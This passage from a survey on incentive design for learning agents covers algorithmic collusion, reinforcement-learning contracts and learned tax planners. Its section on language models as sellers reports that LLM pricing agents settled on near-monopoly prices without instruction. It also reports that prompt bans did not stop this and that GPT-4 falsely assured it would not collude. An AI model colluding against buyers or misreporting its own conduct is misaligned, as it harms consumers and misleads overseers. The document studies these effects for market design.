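Q-learners may be too slow to matter in practice. With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. But profits started to rise much earlier, and companies can train programs before using them. Such training helps only partly, because it fits a program to its training partner. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained sellers new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. The sellers then regained much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

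Slow learning is less of an obstacle to collusion in online advertising, where a bidder that enters 10,000 auctions a day reaches a million in 100 days. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) also finds that some algorithms learn collusive prices much sooner than Q-learners do, though only in a subset of runs. In those runs, each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's, which counters the objection that collusive prices result from failed learning.

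A more serious objection is that the results depend on how the algorithms learn. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work in which sellers competed instead of keeping prices high when their exploration favoured low prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200 without adding training. The sellers then had to spread the same exploration over far more situations, and their index of collusion fell from 0.64 to 0.23. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a pricing study with the same pattern as the auctions, in which learners became competitive only when they saw what every price would have earned, rather than just their own results.

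Learning therefore does not always lead to collusion. But a controller that can't choose the sellers' algorithms has little protection against it, because sellers have no reason to replace an algorithm that keeps their profits high. A study of German petrol stations, cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), also gives some cause for concern. It found that margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

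### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need a long training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. Each copy saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it wrote for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating or avoiding price wars.

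Prices ended up above the competitive level, but the wording of the instructions made a large difference. Profits were nearly at the monopoly level when the instructions repeated the importance of profit, while prices and profits were lower when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Fish and colleagues found that the results also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and were similar in first-price auctions.

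Some of GPT-4's notes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether these notes affected its prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced its plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by a similar amount. Notes about avoiding price wars therefore contribute to the high prices, but the measured effect is too small for them to be the main cause.

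Lee tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four companies with reasoning at its lowest setting. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| The four sellers | Profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 |
| All Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 |
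| All DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 |
| All GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 nano's figure is negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left the market, not because its sellers competed. Mixing models didn't reliably help buyers. The market with one seller of each model was much more competitive, but the market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers came closer to the monopoly profit than a market with either model alone.

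Punishment seems to play only a small part in these markets. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Their prices fell during the first 30 periods and then mostly stopped falling. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, they lowered their prices only about one time in five. These are small models, so the ranking may not hold for the same companies' best models.

### Changes that designers have tested

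Besides announcing the winning bid, Banchio and Skrzypacz tried three other changes to the first-price auction. A minimum bid of 0.20 ruled out the lowest bids but did little else. Adding a third learner made low bids harder to sustain, but low bids returned when the learners put more weight on the future. Adding an outside bidder that bid at random between 0 and 1 pushed the learners' bids up to mostly 0.60 or 0.65, although 0.50 would have been more profitable. Announcing the winning bid was the most effective change, but Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that learners that remember past bids might use the information to collude by taking turns winning.

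A controller can disturb coordination among sellers in a product market by bringing in new sellers. When an additional seller entered and left Calvano and colleagues' market at random, the profit gain fell below 60 per cent. Matching sellers with new partners reduces the gain further at first, but the sellers adapt, so the controller would have to keep changing the market.

A controller should check whether coordination among the agents harms it. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies sellers that choose their prices and their bids for advertising. When searching takes buyers a lot of time or effort, the sellers can learn to bid less for advertising, and their lower costs bring prices below the competitive level. Buyers, sellers and the platform can all gain. The platform can increase its profit further by adjusting its commission, but not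 by setting a minimum bid for advertising.

Telling language models not to collude may not stop them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studies firms that each sell several products, and Lee describes how two such firms divided the market without communicating. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses the same setting to test ways of governing the models. According to Lee, forbidding collusion in the prompt didn't reduce it, but outside enforcement did. A model's own assurance that it won't collude is no more reliable. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and it answered that it would not.

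Enforcement depends on detecting collusion, which is difficult when only the sellers know their costs. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* cites a 2025 simulation in which an audit missed high prices because they looked like competitive prices for sellers with higher costs. In Calvano and colleagues' market, for example, a price of 1.78 is well above the competitive level if sellers have a cost of 1, but is the competitive price if their cost is about 1.35.

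## Can a controller learn a contract for a reinforcement learner?

Most of the contracts so far pay for a single decision. A reinforcement learner usually makes a long series of decisions, and each one affects the situations it faces later. The agent's response to a payment now therefore depends on the payments it expects later, so the controller has to plan the payments together.

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) puts a hidden-action contract into every state of an MDP. The controller sees the current state s and offers a payment b(o) for each possible outcome o. The agent then chooses a hidden action a, and outcome o follows with probability q(o|s, a). The outcome sets the payment, as before, but it also moves the system to a new state, where the controller makes its next offer. Payments can't be negative, and both sides maximise their expected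 total payoff over the whole job.

The controller could instead wait and pay only for the final result. In *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design*, Zhang and Fang (2026) study when it is better to pay partway through. In one of their examples, a teacher gains 5 if a student's program works. Preparing for a mid-term presentation costs the student 1.8 and gives a 90% chance of passing, while a student who doesn't prepare always fails. After a pass, the program is certain to work. After a fail, it has a 10% chance of working, or 80% if the student does extra work, which costs 2.

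The best contract that pays only for a working program pays 2.22 and leaves the teacher with 2.53. Paying 2 for a pass and nothing for the program leaves her with 2.75, because a student who hasn't prepared can't earn the payment by luck. Zhang and Fang find that halfway payments don't help when the halfway state gives no information about the agent's first action, much as the informativeness principle would suggest, though ending the job after a bad halfway state still can.

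### Solving for one side at a time

If the controller's contracts are fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP in which the payments are part of its reward. If the agent's responses are fixed, the controller faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are contracts. Ivanov and colleagues alternate between the two problems:

1. Start with a controller that never pays.
2. Find the agent's best policy, assuming that the controller keeps its present contracts in later states. The policy must include a response to any contract the agent might be offered in the current state.
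3. Find the controller's best contracts against that policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the contracts stop changing.

The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that neither side could gain by changing its policy from any state onwards, even a rarely reached one. If the steps of the job are numbered from 0 to T, the procedure needs at most T + 1 rounds. At the last step, the agent's response depends only on the contract it is offered, so the first round finds the correct contracts for that step. In the second round, the agent values the last states correctly, which lets the controller find the correct contracts for the step before. Each later round moves back one more step, until step 0.

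A linear program sets the payments in each state. It is the one for a single decision, except that the agent now also considers the future. Let K(s, a) be everything the agent expects from action a apart from the immediate payment, which is its later earnings minus its costs. The incentive constraint for an action a* is then

Σ q(o|s, a*)b(o) + K(s, a*) ≥ Σ q(o|s, a)b(o) + K(s, a) for every other action a

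The controller finds the cheapest contract for each action and then induces the action that leaves it with the most, counting later states.

### Three states and a threat

In an example from Ivanov and colleagues, the agent acts in a first state, moves to a left or a right state, and acts once more. In every state, working costs the agent 0.8 and produces outcome L with probability 0.9, while not working costs nothing and produces L with probability 0.1. Outcome L is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the controller, and the other outcome is worth nothing. In the first state, L also leads to the left state.

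In either of the last two states, a payment of b for L makes the agent work if

0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b

so b = 1. The agent then gains 0.1 on average and the controller keeps 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5. Since the agent gains the same in both states, it has no preference between them, and the controller also has to pay 1 in the first state. Over the whole job, the controller gains 1 and the agent 0.2.

Now suppose the controller can commit in advance and announces that it will never pay in the right state. The left state is still worth 0.1 to the agent and the right state is worth nothing, so the agent has an extra reason to produce L in the first state, and a payment of 0.9 there is enough. Ivanov and colleagues calculate the controller's gain as 1.04. This number omits the right state, where an idle agent still produces L one time in ten. Including it raises the gain to about 1.06.

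The agent's gain falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The controller gets 0.06 of the difference. The other 0.04 is lost because even an agent that works in the first state ends up in the right-hand state one time in ten, and the controller doesn't pay it to work there.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is the best outcome a controller can get by committing in advance. Without a binding commitment, the threat to refuse payment isn't credible, because once the agent is in the right state the controller gains 0.5 by paying and only about 0.16 by refusing. Ivanov and colleagues prefer the subgame-perfect solution for learning agents partly for this reason, and partly because learners explore and make mistakes, each of which could leave both sides worse off under a threat.

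If the controller can see the agent's actions, the two solutions are the same, and the alternating procedure finds them in one round. The controller pays exactly what the agent gives up by taking the desired action, so the agent gains nothing from the contract and the controller has no gain to threaten to take away.

When actions are hidden and the job has no fixed end, the procedure may never settle. Ivanov and colleagues give an example with two states in which the controller gains 1.5 whenever the system moves from one to the other. In the first round, the agent expects no later payments, and an offer of 1.25 in the first state seems enough to get the agent to work there. But an agent that expects this offer every time can stay in the first state, do nothing and still collect the payment one time in ten. To get it to work, the controller would now have to pay 1.65, more than the 1.5 it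 gains from the move. The controller therefore withdraws the offer, and the cycle starts again.

### Learning the payments

The alternating procedure, as described so far, assumes that the controller knows the MDP. To remove this assumption, Ivanov and colleagues train two neural networks by Q-learning. One estimates K(s, a) for the agent, and the other estimates how much the controller can gain in the long run by inducing each action. The linear program computes the payments from the first network's estimates.

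They tested this on projects with ten stages and 1,023 possible states, where they could calculate the exact solution. When the agent always responded perfectly, the controller's gain was about 2 per cent below the optimum. The controller chose the right action to induce in only about 90 per cent of states, so most of its mistakes were probably in states that were rarely reached or mattered little.

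The theory does not guarantee a result this good, because a payment that is even slightly too low can make the agent stop working, as in the earlier work-or-shirk example. Paying slightly more than seems necessary, which Ivanov and colleagues call nudging, prevents this. The linear program must make the desired action better for the agent by a margin of twice the largest error in the controller's estimates of the agent's values, because the controller may undervalue one action and overvalue another. In the last states of the three-state example, an error of 0.02 requires a margin of 0.04, which raises the payment from 1 to 1.05 and leaves the controller with about 0.46 instead of 0.5.

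Nudging costs more when the outcome is weak evidence of which action the agent took. In the example, working raises the probability of L by 0.8, so a margin of 0.04 raises the payment by 0.04/0.8 = 0.05. If working raised the probability by only 0.1, the same margin would raise the payment by 0.4.

### The Coin Game

Ivanov and colleagues also tested their method on two agents in the Coin Game, a standard test of cooperation. A red and a blue agent move around a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps and pick up red and blue coins. An agent earns a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so taking the other agent's coin can deprive that agent of more than the taker gains. Agents that learn independently take coins of both colours, although both agents would do better if each left the other's coins alone.

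The controller recommends an action to each agent at every step and pays the agent for following it. In this experiment the controller sees the agents' actions, so the difficulty comes from how the agents affect each other. Like the mediator that steers no-regret learners, the controller tries to set payments that make the desired action best for each agent whatever the other agent does.

The exact payments would depend on everything the other agent might do later. The controller therefore trained on a simplification, in which each agent followed either all or none of the recommendations in a game. To test the result, Ivanov and colleagues froze the controller's networks and trained new agents from scratch under its contracts. The controller had no access to these agents' internals.

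The new agents came close to the highest possible total reward. The controller paid them just above 30 per cent of that total, and they followed its recommendations in about 80 to 90 per cent of states. Ivanov and colleagues found that each agent's own policy earned about the same on average as the recommended one, so the agents had little to gain by deviating.

A simpler scheme with the same budget paid a fixed share of the total reward in every state. Total reward was much lower, because the scheme paid too much in some states and too little in others. The controller therefore had to learn which states to pay in.

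The method did worse on a smaller, 3-by-3 grid. In training, payments of about 30 per cent again seemed to be enough, but the new agents found policies that earned them 5 to 10 per cent more than the recommended ones, and the learned contract did no better than a fixed share. After Ivanov and colleagues raised the payments by 10 per cent of the total reward, the agents reached the optimum, while a fixed share with the same larger budget still fell short. They chose this increase after seeing the failure, so a controller that hadn't tested its contract on new agents would not have known to raise the payments.

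The new agents in both experiments had the same rewards as those in training, so the results don't show how the contract would work on agents with different rewards. The controller also weighted the agents' reward ten times as heavily as payment. For a controller that weights both equally, the gain may not be worth 30 per cent of the total.

### Remembering how the agent got there

The contracts above depend only on the current state. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a controller that can commit sometimes gains by using contracts that also depend on the past.

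In the example, the agent first chooses between a good route, which costs it 1/4 and is worth 1 to the controller, and a bad route, which costs nothing and is worth nothing. Both lead to the same state, where the agent does a second task. Full effort costs 1/2 and always produces a result worth 2. Half-hearted effort costs 1/8 and produces that result half the time.

If contracts depend only on the current state, the controller pays 1/4 for the good route. On the second task, the agent makes full effort only if the payment p satisfies p − 1/2 ≥ p/2 − 1/8. The smallest such payment is p = 3/4, which leaves the agent a gain of 1/4. The controller keeps 3/4 + 5/4 = 2.

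The controller can instead pay nothing for the route and offer 3/4 on the second task only if the agent took the good route. On the good route, the agent spends 1/4 at first and gains 1/4 later, so it is no worse off than on the bad route, where it earns nothing. The controller now keeps 9/4. The rent it had to pay the agent on the second task anyway now also rewards the agent for choosing the good route.

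Bollini and colleagues prove that, if the controller can commit, finding a nearly optimal contract with memory takes polynomial time, even though the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the job. Under the same condition, finding even a nearly optimal contract based only on the state and the time is NP-hard.

The controller can summarise the whole history in one number, the amount it has promised the agent from that point on. In the example, this promise is 1/4 after the good route and 0 after the bad one. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and calculates the controller's best result for each state and each promise on a fine grid.

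Because the promises are rounded, the agent may gain up to a small amount ε by deviating. To correct for this, the controller reduces every payment by a fraction √ε and adds the same fraction of its own reward for the outcome. In a job of H steps, where the controller's reward is at most 1 per step, the controller loses at most (H + 1)√ε from this change. For three steps and ε = 0.0001, the loss is at most 0.04.

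This kind of threat works only if the agent knows about it. An agent that computes its best response can read the contract, but one that learns by trial and error may have to take the bad route and go unpaid several times before it learns of the threat. It must also be able to tell the two cases apart. A Q-learner that keeps one table entry for the shared state, regardless of the offer, would average the two cases and miss the threat.

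### Fixed budgets and unknown environments

*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024) gives the controller a fixed budget B for payments instead of subtracting them from its reward. The controller attaches a non-negative bonus to each state-action pair, and the bonuses may total at most B. The agent maximises its own reward plus the bonuses, while the controller maximises only its own reward.

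Suppose the controller in the three-state example can see the agent's actions. If it offers a bonus of 0.8 for working in each state, it gets 2.8. This takes a budget of 2.4, because the budget must cover every bonus offered, even though the agent collects only 1.6. With a budget of 1.6, the controller should drop the bonus for the right state, which the agent rarely reaches, and it still gets 2.68. Finding the best bonuses is NP-hard in general, but Ivanov and colleagues note that *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* gives efficient approximations for two special kinds of MDP.

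In *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) study a controller that has to learn the environment while it pays the agent. Payments depend on the next state, and the controller sees the agent's action only after each step. If the environment is known, they find the contracts by working backwards from the last step. They call the result optimal, but this method chooses the best contract in each state separately, so it finds the subgame-perfect solution. A controller that can commit may do better, as the three-state example shows.

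If the environment is unknown, the controller loses something while it learns. When it knows the agent's costs, its total loss over T repetitions of the job grows like √T, even if the agent plans ahead. When it doesn't know them, Wu and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which grows like T^(2/3) and covers only jobs with a single step. If we ignore constants, the average loss after a million repetitions is 0.001 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The constants may matter a lot, since Wu and colleagues acknowledge a large one for jobs with several steps.

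*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) lets both the controller and the agent learn. The controller first tries different payments to estimate how much it takes to change the agent's choices, then uses the estimates to steer the agent. Helou proves that the average loss in total welfare goes to zero if the agent explores enough and has low enough regret. The controller pays for actions it can see, so the result doesn't cover hidden actions.

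### When the agent misjudges the world

An agent may respond perfectly to a contract under its own model of the world, but that model may be wrong. Suppose an agent in one of the last states of the three-state example thinks that working succeeds with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9. At a payment of 1 it expects to lose 0.1 by working, so it does nothing. The controller has to offer 1.33 to get it to work, which reduces the controller's gain from 0.5 to 0.2.

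In *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) adapt the linear program to such agents. The controller minimises the expected payment under the true probabilities, but the incentive constraints use the probabilities the agent believes.

This also allows the controller to profit from the agent's mistakes. If the agent thinks that working always succeeds and doing nothing never does, a payment of 0.8 is enough. The controller then keeps 0.68, while the agent receives 0.72 on average for work that costs it 0.8. Limited liability doesn't prevent this loss, because it only rules out fines. In simulations with five states and three steps, Yılmaz and colleagues also found that, on average, the controller promised more to agents with a wrong model than to agents with the right one, but paid them less and gained more.

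The controller may not know what the agent believes, so Yılmaz and colleagues give it about 300 candidate models, one of which is the agent's. Before each run of the job, the controller picks a model at random, weighted by its current probability, and offers the contract that would be best if that model were the agent's. After the run, it updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule. Only the agent's choices help to identify its model, because what happens after each choice follows the true probabilities, whatever the agent believes.

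Over 200 runs of three steps each, the controller identified the right model. With only one step per run, it sometimes failed because it rarely saw the agent in some states. When the right model wasn't on the list, the controller often couldn't settle on one, though it lost less if the list contained models close to the agent's. Yılmaz and colleagues have not yet proved that the method works in general.

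The agent in these simulations never corrects its model, even when outcomes repeatedly contradict it, but a reinforcement learner would. An overconfident learner that kept losing 0.08 would eventually stop working, so a contract that exploits its mistakes would stop being profitable.

### What the controller has to know or see

The methods differ in how much access to the agent they need.

| Method | What the controller needs to know about the agent | Does it see the agent's actions? |
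|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues | Its estimated values, during training only | No, except in the Coin Game |
| Bollini and colleagues | Its costs | No |
| *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* | Its rewards | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues, jobs with several steps | Its costs | Yes, after each step |
| Yılmaz and colleagues | Its costs and a list of models it might hold | Yes |
| Helou | That its regret is low and it explores enough | Yes |

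In every row, the controller either sees the agent's actions or knows its costs, rewards or values. A controller that hires another company's agent may be able to do neither. It could train its contracts on a copy of the agent, as in the Coin Game, but only if it knew what rewards to give the copy. Ivanov and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a neural network could instead learn how much the controller gains from each contract without access to the agent's values.

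## Can a controller learn rules for a whole population of learners?

A tax system or a platform's fee schedule applies the same rules to many agents, and what one agent does changes what the others can earn. If the agents learn, the controller faces a two-level problem. At the lower level, each agent improves its policy under the current rules. At the upper level, the controller improves the rules in response to the agents' behaviour. Each level keeps changing the conditions under which the other learns.

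Suppose a worker who earns z pays a share τ of it in tax, and the effort costs the worker z²/200. The worker's best choice is z = 100(1 − τ), and the controller collects R = τz. At a tax of 20 per cent, the worker earns 80 and the controller collects 16. If the controller tries 90 per cent and measures revenue before the worker reacts, it records 72. Once the worker has adapted, revenue is 9. The best rate is 50 per cent, which raises 25. The effect of a small tax increase has two parts:

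dR/dτ = z + τ·dz/dτ

The first part is immediate, and the second comes from the worker's response. At a tax of 80 per cent, the two parts are 20 and −80, so a controller that leaves out the second will raise a tax that it should cut. The worker can also go wrong. If it has learned under a 90 per cent tax that work hardly pays, it may stop working, and then it won't notice when the tax falls.

Methods for learning rules differ mainly in how they account for the agents' response.

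### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a tax planner and its taxpayers together by reinforcement learning, so the planner learned by trial how agents respond. In the main version of their simulated economy, four agents move around a 25-by-25 grid for 1,000 steps, collecting wood and stone, trading them, and building houses. A house takes one unit of each material and earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Moving, collecting, trading and building all take labour, and each extra coin is worth less to an agent than the one before.

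The 1,000 steps form ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it divides the revenue equally among the agents. It observes what the agents own and trade, but not their skills. Zheng and colleagues tried two global objectives. One multiplies total coins by a measure of equality, which is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one agent has everything. The other adds up the agents' utilities, giving more weight to poorer agents.

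If everything started at once, the agents would pay for labour long before they learned to earn anything, and they might learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulties gradually:

1. The agents first learn without taxes, while the cost of labour rises slowly to its full level. (The paper gives the length of this stage as 50 million steps in the text and 25 million in a table.)
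2. Taxes then begin, with a maximum rate of 10 per cent that rises over time. Otherwise, a planner that experimented with very high rates could discourage the agents from improving.
3. At first, a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation, keeps the planner's rates varied, so the agents learn to respond to many different taxes. The bonus then shrinks, and the planner and agents adapt to each other for the rest of a billion steps.

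The main benchmark was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate on an extra coin of income at

τ = (1 − G)/(1 − G + a·e)

where G is the weight that the controller gives to people above that income, a describes how incomes are distributed around it, and e is the elasticity, which measures how strongly income responds to tax. In a simple economy where 100 workers each make one decision, the formula is optimal, and the planner learned almost the same rates. In the larger economy, the planner did better than the formula. With four agents, it improved weighted welfare by 8 per cent and the product of equality and productivity by 12 per cent. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent.

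The formula falls short there because it assumes that one person's response to tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, only the most skilled builder earns enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. When the tax on that bracket rises, this builder buys less wood and stone, so the two least skilled agents, who sell them, earn less. A standard regression on the simulated data gives an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula works best with a value of about 3. If G is 0.2 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 31 per cent, and an elasticity of 3 gives 12 per cent. Zheng and colleagues searched for the elasticity that worked best and used it in the formula, so poor tuning doesn't explain the planner's advantage.

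The agents also learned to avoid tax. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 10 per cent on the rest. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays only 60. High earners in the simulation shifted income between years like this whenever the schedule had lower rates on higher income, as the learned schedules did. They didn't under a version of the American federal schedule, whose rates only rise. The planner's gains already include the effect of this avoidance.

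*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive" because the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen objective and agents can respond only in ways the simulation includes.

### Bigger populations and hidden traits

Later work simulated larger populations. Rawat describes a 2025 method that handles 1,000 taxpayers by summarising them as a distribution of states and actions, so it doesn't have to track every pair of agents. In its simulator, output per person was four times as high as under Saez's formula and nineteen times as high as under the 2022 American tax schedule. It is hard to believe that any real tax reform would make so large a difference, and the results probably reflect the simulator more than the taxes.

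Trying out rules on a real population is slow and expensive, so a controller might first learn a model of the population and train on that. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* for agents with hidden traits, such as skills or preferences. One network infers each agent's traits from a complete record of behaviour, and another uses those traits to predict how the population will respond to a rule. The controller trains on a mixture of real and predicted responses. The complete record isn't available while the controller is making decisions, so a third network learns to estimate the traits from what has happened so far.

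Zhang and colleagues tested the method on choosing sites for facilities, arranging agents into teams, and setting taxes in the AI Economist's economy. In the first two tasks, it reached a given level of performance with less training than the alternatives and ended with higher rewards. In the tax task, it matched the productivity of a planner trained without a model and achieved more equality. The method's derivation assumes that an agent with given traits always responds to a rule in the same way. The good result in the tax task is encouraging because the taxpayers were still learning, which violated this assumption, but the model would presumably go out of date if their behaviour changed quickly.

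### Learning to Incentivize Others

A controller can also calculate how the rewards it gives will change what an agent learns. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). Its agents are equals that can reward one another, so each acts as a controller towards the rest.

One might simply give every agent an extra action, "pay another agent", and let reinforcement learning do the rest. But the payer bears the cost at once, while the recipient changes its behaviour only in later episodes, after it has updated its policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what follows in the same episode, so paying looks like a waste. LIO therefore trains the payments separately:

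1. The agents play one episode. The recipient then updates its policy parameters from θ to

   θ′ = θ + β Σ ∇log π(aₜ|oₜ)·Gₜ(η)

   This is the usual policy update, with step size β and the recipient's observation oₜ in place of the state. The discounted reward Gₜ now includes the payments, so it depends on the payer's parameters η.
2. The agents play a second episode, in which the recipient uses θ′.
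3. The payer moves η in the direction

   (∂θ′/∂η)ᵀ·∂J/∂θ′ − α·∂L/∂η

   where J is the payer's own reward in the second episode, L is what it paid in the first, and α is the weight on that cost.

The first factor in step 3 comes from differentiating the recipient's update:

∂θ′/∂η = β Σ ∇log π(aₜ|oₜ)·(∂Gₜ/∂η)ᵀ

Suppose pulling a lever costs the recipient 1 and earns the payer 10. The recipient pulls it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), β and α are both 1, and the payer currently offers nothing. If p is 0.5, raising the offer slightly gains the payer 0.62 per unit through the recipient's next update and costs it 0.5, so the payer starts making offers. If p is 0.05, the gain is 0.02 and the cost is 0.05, so the payer keeps offering nothing. A recipient that learned to pull the lever would earn the payer 10 every time, but LIO looks only one update ahead. Yang and colleagues acknowledge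 that the cost can drive payments to zero before the payments have had a measurable effect, and they kept their agents exploring partly so that the effect would show.

To calculate the update, the payer needs to know the recipient's policy parameters, observations, actions and rewards, and how the recipient learns. In a second version, the payer estimates the policy parameters from the recipient's actions, but it still needs the rest. Another company's agent is unlikely to reveal all this.

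The main experiment, the Escape Room, resembles the lever example. An agent gains 10 for leaving through a door, which opens only while another agent pulls a lever, and loses 1 for any move that doesn't lead out. The best total is 9 for two agents, and 8 for three agents when two must pull. LIO agents came close to both totals in 20 runs, and the version with estimated parameters also succeeded, but more slowly. Ordinary learners never cooperated. Agents with a "pay" action sometimes did, but their results varied widely between runs.

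Yang and colleagues also tested LIO in Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if someone removes waste from a river. One agent became the cleaner, and the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

LIO doesn't always help the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate. But when Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent rewarded the other for cooperating and defected itself, so their combined payoff was about −3 instead of the −2 from mutual cooperation.

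### Incentives that survive changing rewards

Learned payments can also become too small or too large when the stakes change. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that LIO agents cooperate in the original prisoner's dilemma but not reliably when all the payoffs are rescaled, even though the best strategies stay the same. One reason is the cap on payments, which Yang and colleagues set at 3 in this game. If every payoff were ten times larger, an agent would gain 10 by defecting against a cooperator, which is more than any payment within the cap could offset.

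DRIVE, a method from Altmann and colleagues, calculates payments from the agents' rewards instead of using a fixed amount. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. A neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The reporting agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

Suppose one agent defects and reports its reward of 0, and its cooperating partner, whose average is −3, replies with −3. This swaps their rewards, so the defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does, since it earns −1 instead of −3 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −2 against a defector. Multiplying all the rewards by ten, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change this comparison.

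Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE aligns incentives with cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, but they don't prove that learners will always find the cooperative outcome. The proof covers changes that affect every agent's rewards in the same way. DRIVE depends on honest reports, and a defector would do better to stay silent, so the method suits a controller that writes the agents' code better than one that deals with agents written by others.

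### Contracts that agents propose themselves

In LIO, agents can't refuse the rewards they are given. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets agents agree on the rules. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract that specifies how much reward agents transfer to each other for each state and combination of actions. The contract takes effect only if all the agents accept it. It then commits them to these transfers for the whole game, but they can still choose any action.

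In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract can make any defector transfer 1.5 to the other agent. A lone defector then gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, and the cooperator gets −3 + 1.5 = −1.5. Both agents cooperate because cooperating earns more whatever the other agent does: −1 instead of −1.5 against a cooperator, and −1.5 instead of −2 against a defector. Both would also accept the contract, since without it they would defect and get −2 each.

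Christoffersen and colleagues prove that this works in every Markov game (an MDP with several agents) where everyone can see the state and all the actions. If one agent proposes and the possible contracts are rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. The main steps of the argument are:

1. An agent that refuses gets what it would have had without a contract, so it never accepts less. The proposer can therefore get at most the best possible total minus these amounts.
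2. The proposer can reach this limit. Its contract penalises every departure from the best joint plan and includes a payment on signing that leaves each of the others no better off than if they had refused.
3. A contract that led to a lower total would leave less for the proposer, so it never proposes one.

The transfers always add up to zero, yet Holmström's result about teams doesn't apply, because this contract can depend on who did what.

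The second step also shows that the proposer can keep the whole gain from the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can charge the other agent 1 for signing. The proposer then gets 0, and the other agent gets −2, as it would without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues show that letting several agents make proposals, which might seem fairer, can lead to equilibria with a lower total payoff, because an agent may use one contract to improve its bargaining position for the next.

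They tested the idea with reinforcement learners in five games with 2, 4 and 8 agents. For the first nine tenths of training, the agents played under randomly chosen contracts and learned how to act under each. The agents then kept this behaviour fixed and learned which contracts to propose and accept. As in the AI Economist, the agents trained under a wide range of rules before anyone optimised the rules.

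The totals were far above those of separately trained agents in almost every case. The exception was a harvesting game with only two agents, which rarely interfered with each other and did best without a contract. In the more complex games, the totals usually matched or exceeded those of a single program that controlled all the agents. That program has to search through all combinations of actions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of agents.

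The designers gave each game a ready-made form of contract with a single number left to choose, such as a payment of up to 0.2 for every piece of waste an agent removes from the river. This helped the agents a lot, because they didn't have to discover that cleaning was worth paying for.

### Differentiating through an equilibrium

*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) trains a network to write the whole contract. A second network, trained in advance, predicts how agents will behave in any given game, so the controller can differentiate the prediction and doesn't have to wait for simulated agents to learn.

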